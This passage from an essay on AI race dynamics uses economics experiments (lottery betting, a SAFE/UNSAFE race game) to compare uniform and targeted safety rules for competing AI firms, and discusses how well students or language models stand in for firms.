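Competition can also encourage risks that nobody gains from taking. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, gave 192 Norwegian students 100 points in each of 15 rounds and let them bet any number of those points on a lottery with a 20% chance of winning. Only the student with the most points won cash. The best strategy was to bet nothing, because everyone else would probably lose their bets. Students still bet 18 points on average against one rival and 37 against three. When they were also told the winner's score after each round, the average rose to about 50.

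Practice made students more careful, especially when they had only one rival. In that case, the share who bet nothing rose from 35% in the first round to 75% in the last. With three rivals and news of the winner's score, it reached only 21% or 34%, depending on how much the lottery paid. Experience might therefore make players in the AI race more careful, but it may have less effect in a crowded race where everyone hears about the winners.

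### What the players' choices imply for a rule

The human results allow a rough estimate of what a rule would have achieved in this game. Each UNSAFE choice adds one point to the two players' combined income, and the winner risks losing everything. The table assumes that players choose UNSAFE at the observed rates, that winners are no more careless than losers, and that there are no ties. If anything, these assumptions make the race without a rule look slightly better than it was.

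| Maximum setback risk | Average points per player, no rule | Average points per player, SAFE required |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 59 |
| 60% | 45 | 59 |
| 90% | 35 | 59 |

A uniform rule would raise the average across the three races from 47 to 59, and exempting the 10% race would add less than one point. Targeting gains so little partly because speed does not bring the prize any sooner in this game. It would gain more in a race where speed did. The larger departure from the 2020 model is in the 90% race, where firms in the model choose SAFE without a rule. At the rates these players chose UNSAFE, a rule in that race would gain them 24 points each.

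The results also weaken the case for letting firms sort themselves by risk, as they would under a uniform fine or a voluntary pledge. Both depend on firms noticing when a race is dangerous enough to make caution worthwhile, and people who behave the same way at 60% and 90% risk may not notice. They might respond better to a guaranteed fine than to a possible setback, but the experiment did not include fines.

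Fernández Domingos and Han suggest reducing the pressure to match a careless rival through transparency, monitoring and credible commitments. Transparency alone seems unlikely to be enough, because their players already saw everything their rivals did and still chose UNSAFE more than half the time. Learning the winner's score led Eriksen and Kvaløy's students to take more risks. It may help more to publicise careful conduct, or to reveal careless conduct only when a penalty follows.

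No published experiment appears to compare uniform and targeted safety rules in a technology race. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested a related idea, in which people faced strict or lenient inspection depending on their record of compliance. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted, which suggests that targeting may also achieve less in practice than models predict. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation* (2025), language models play regulators, developers and users, and full trust from users makes good conduct by the others more likely. That setup could be adapted to compare the two kinds of rule. A proper test would need races in which skipping precautions benefits both players and races in which it hurts them, with groups playing under no rule, a uniform rule and a targeted rule.

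### How far players can stand in for firms

The participants in the race experiment were 28 years old on average, competed for £2 and had two minutes for each decision. A company has months to decide, employs specialists to estimate risks and may be ruined by a mistake, which should make it more responsive to risk than the participants were. It also has investors and managers who judge it against its rivals, and this could make it more competitive.

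*Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they saw a ranking, even if it did not affect their pay. Students did so only when money depended on their rank. Experiments with students may therefore understate how strongly professionals react to falling behind.

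Language models are weaker substitutes for firms than human participants are, because their choices vary widely between models and with the wording of the prompt. But they are cheap enough that researchers can use them to find flaws in an experiment before running it with people. Evidence about how firms would respond to a rule has to come from people who make such decisions for a living, or from industries where similar rules already apply.
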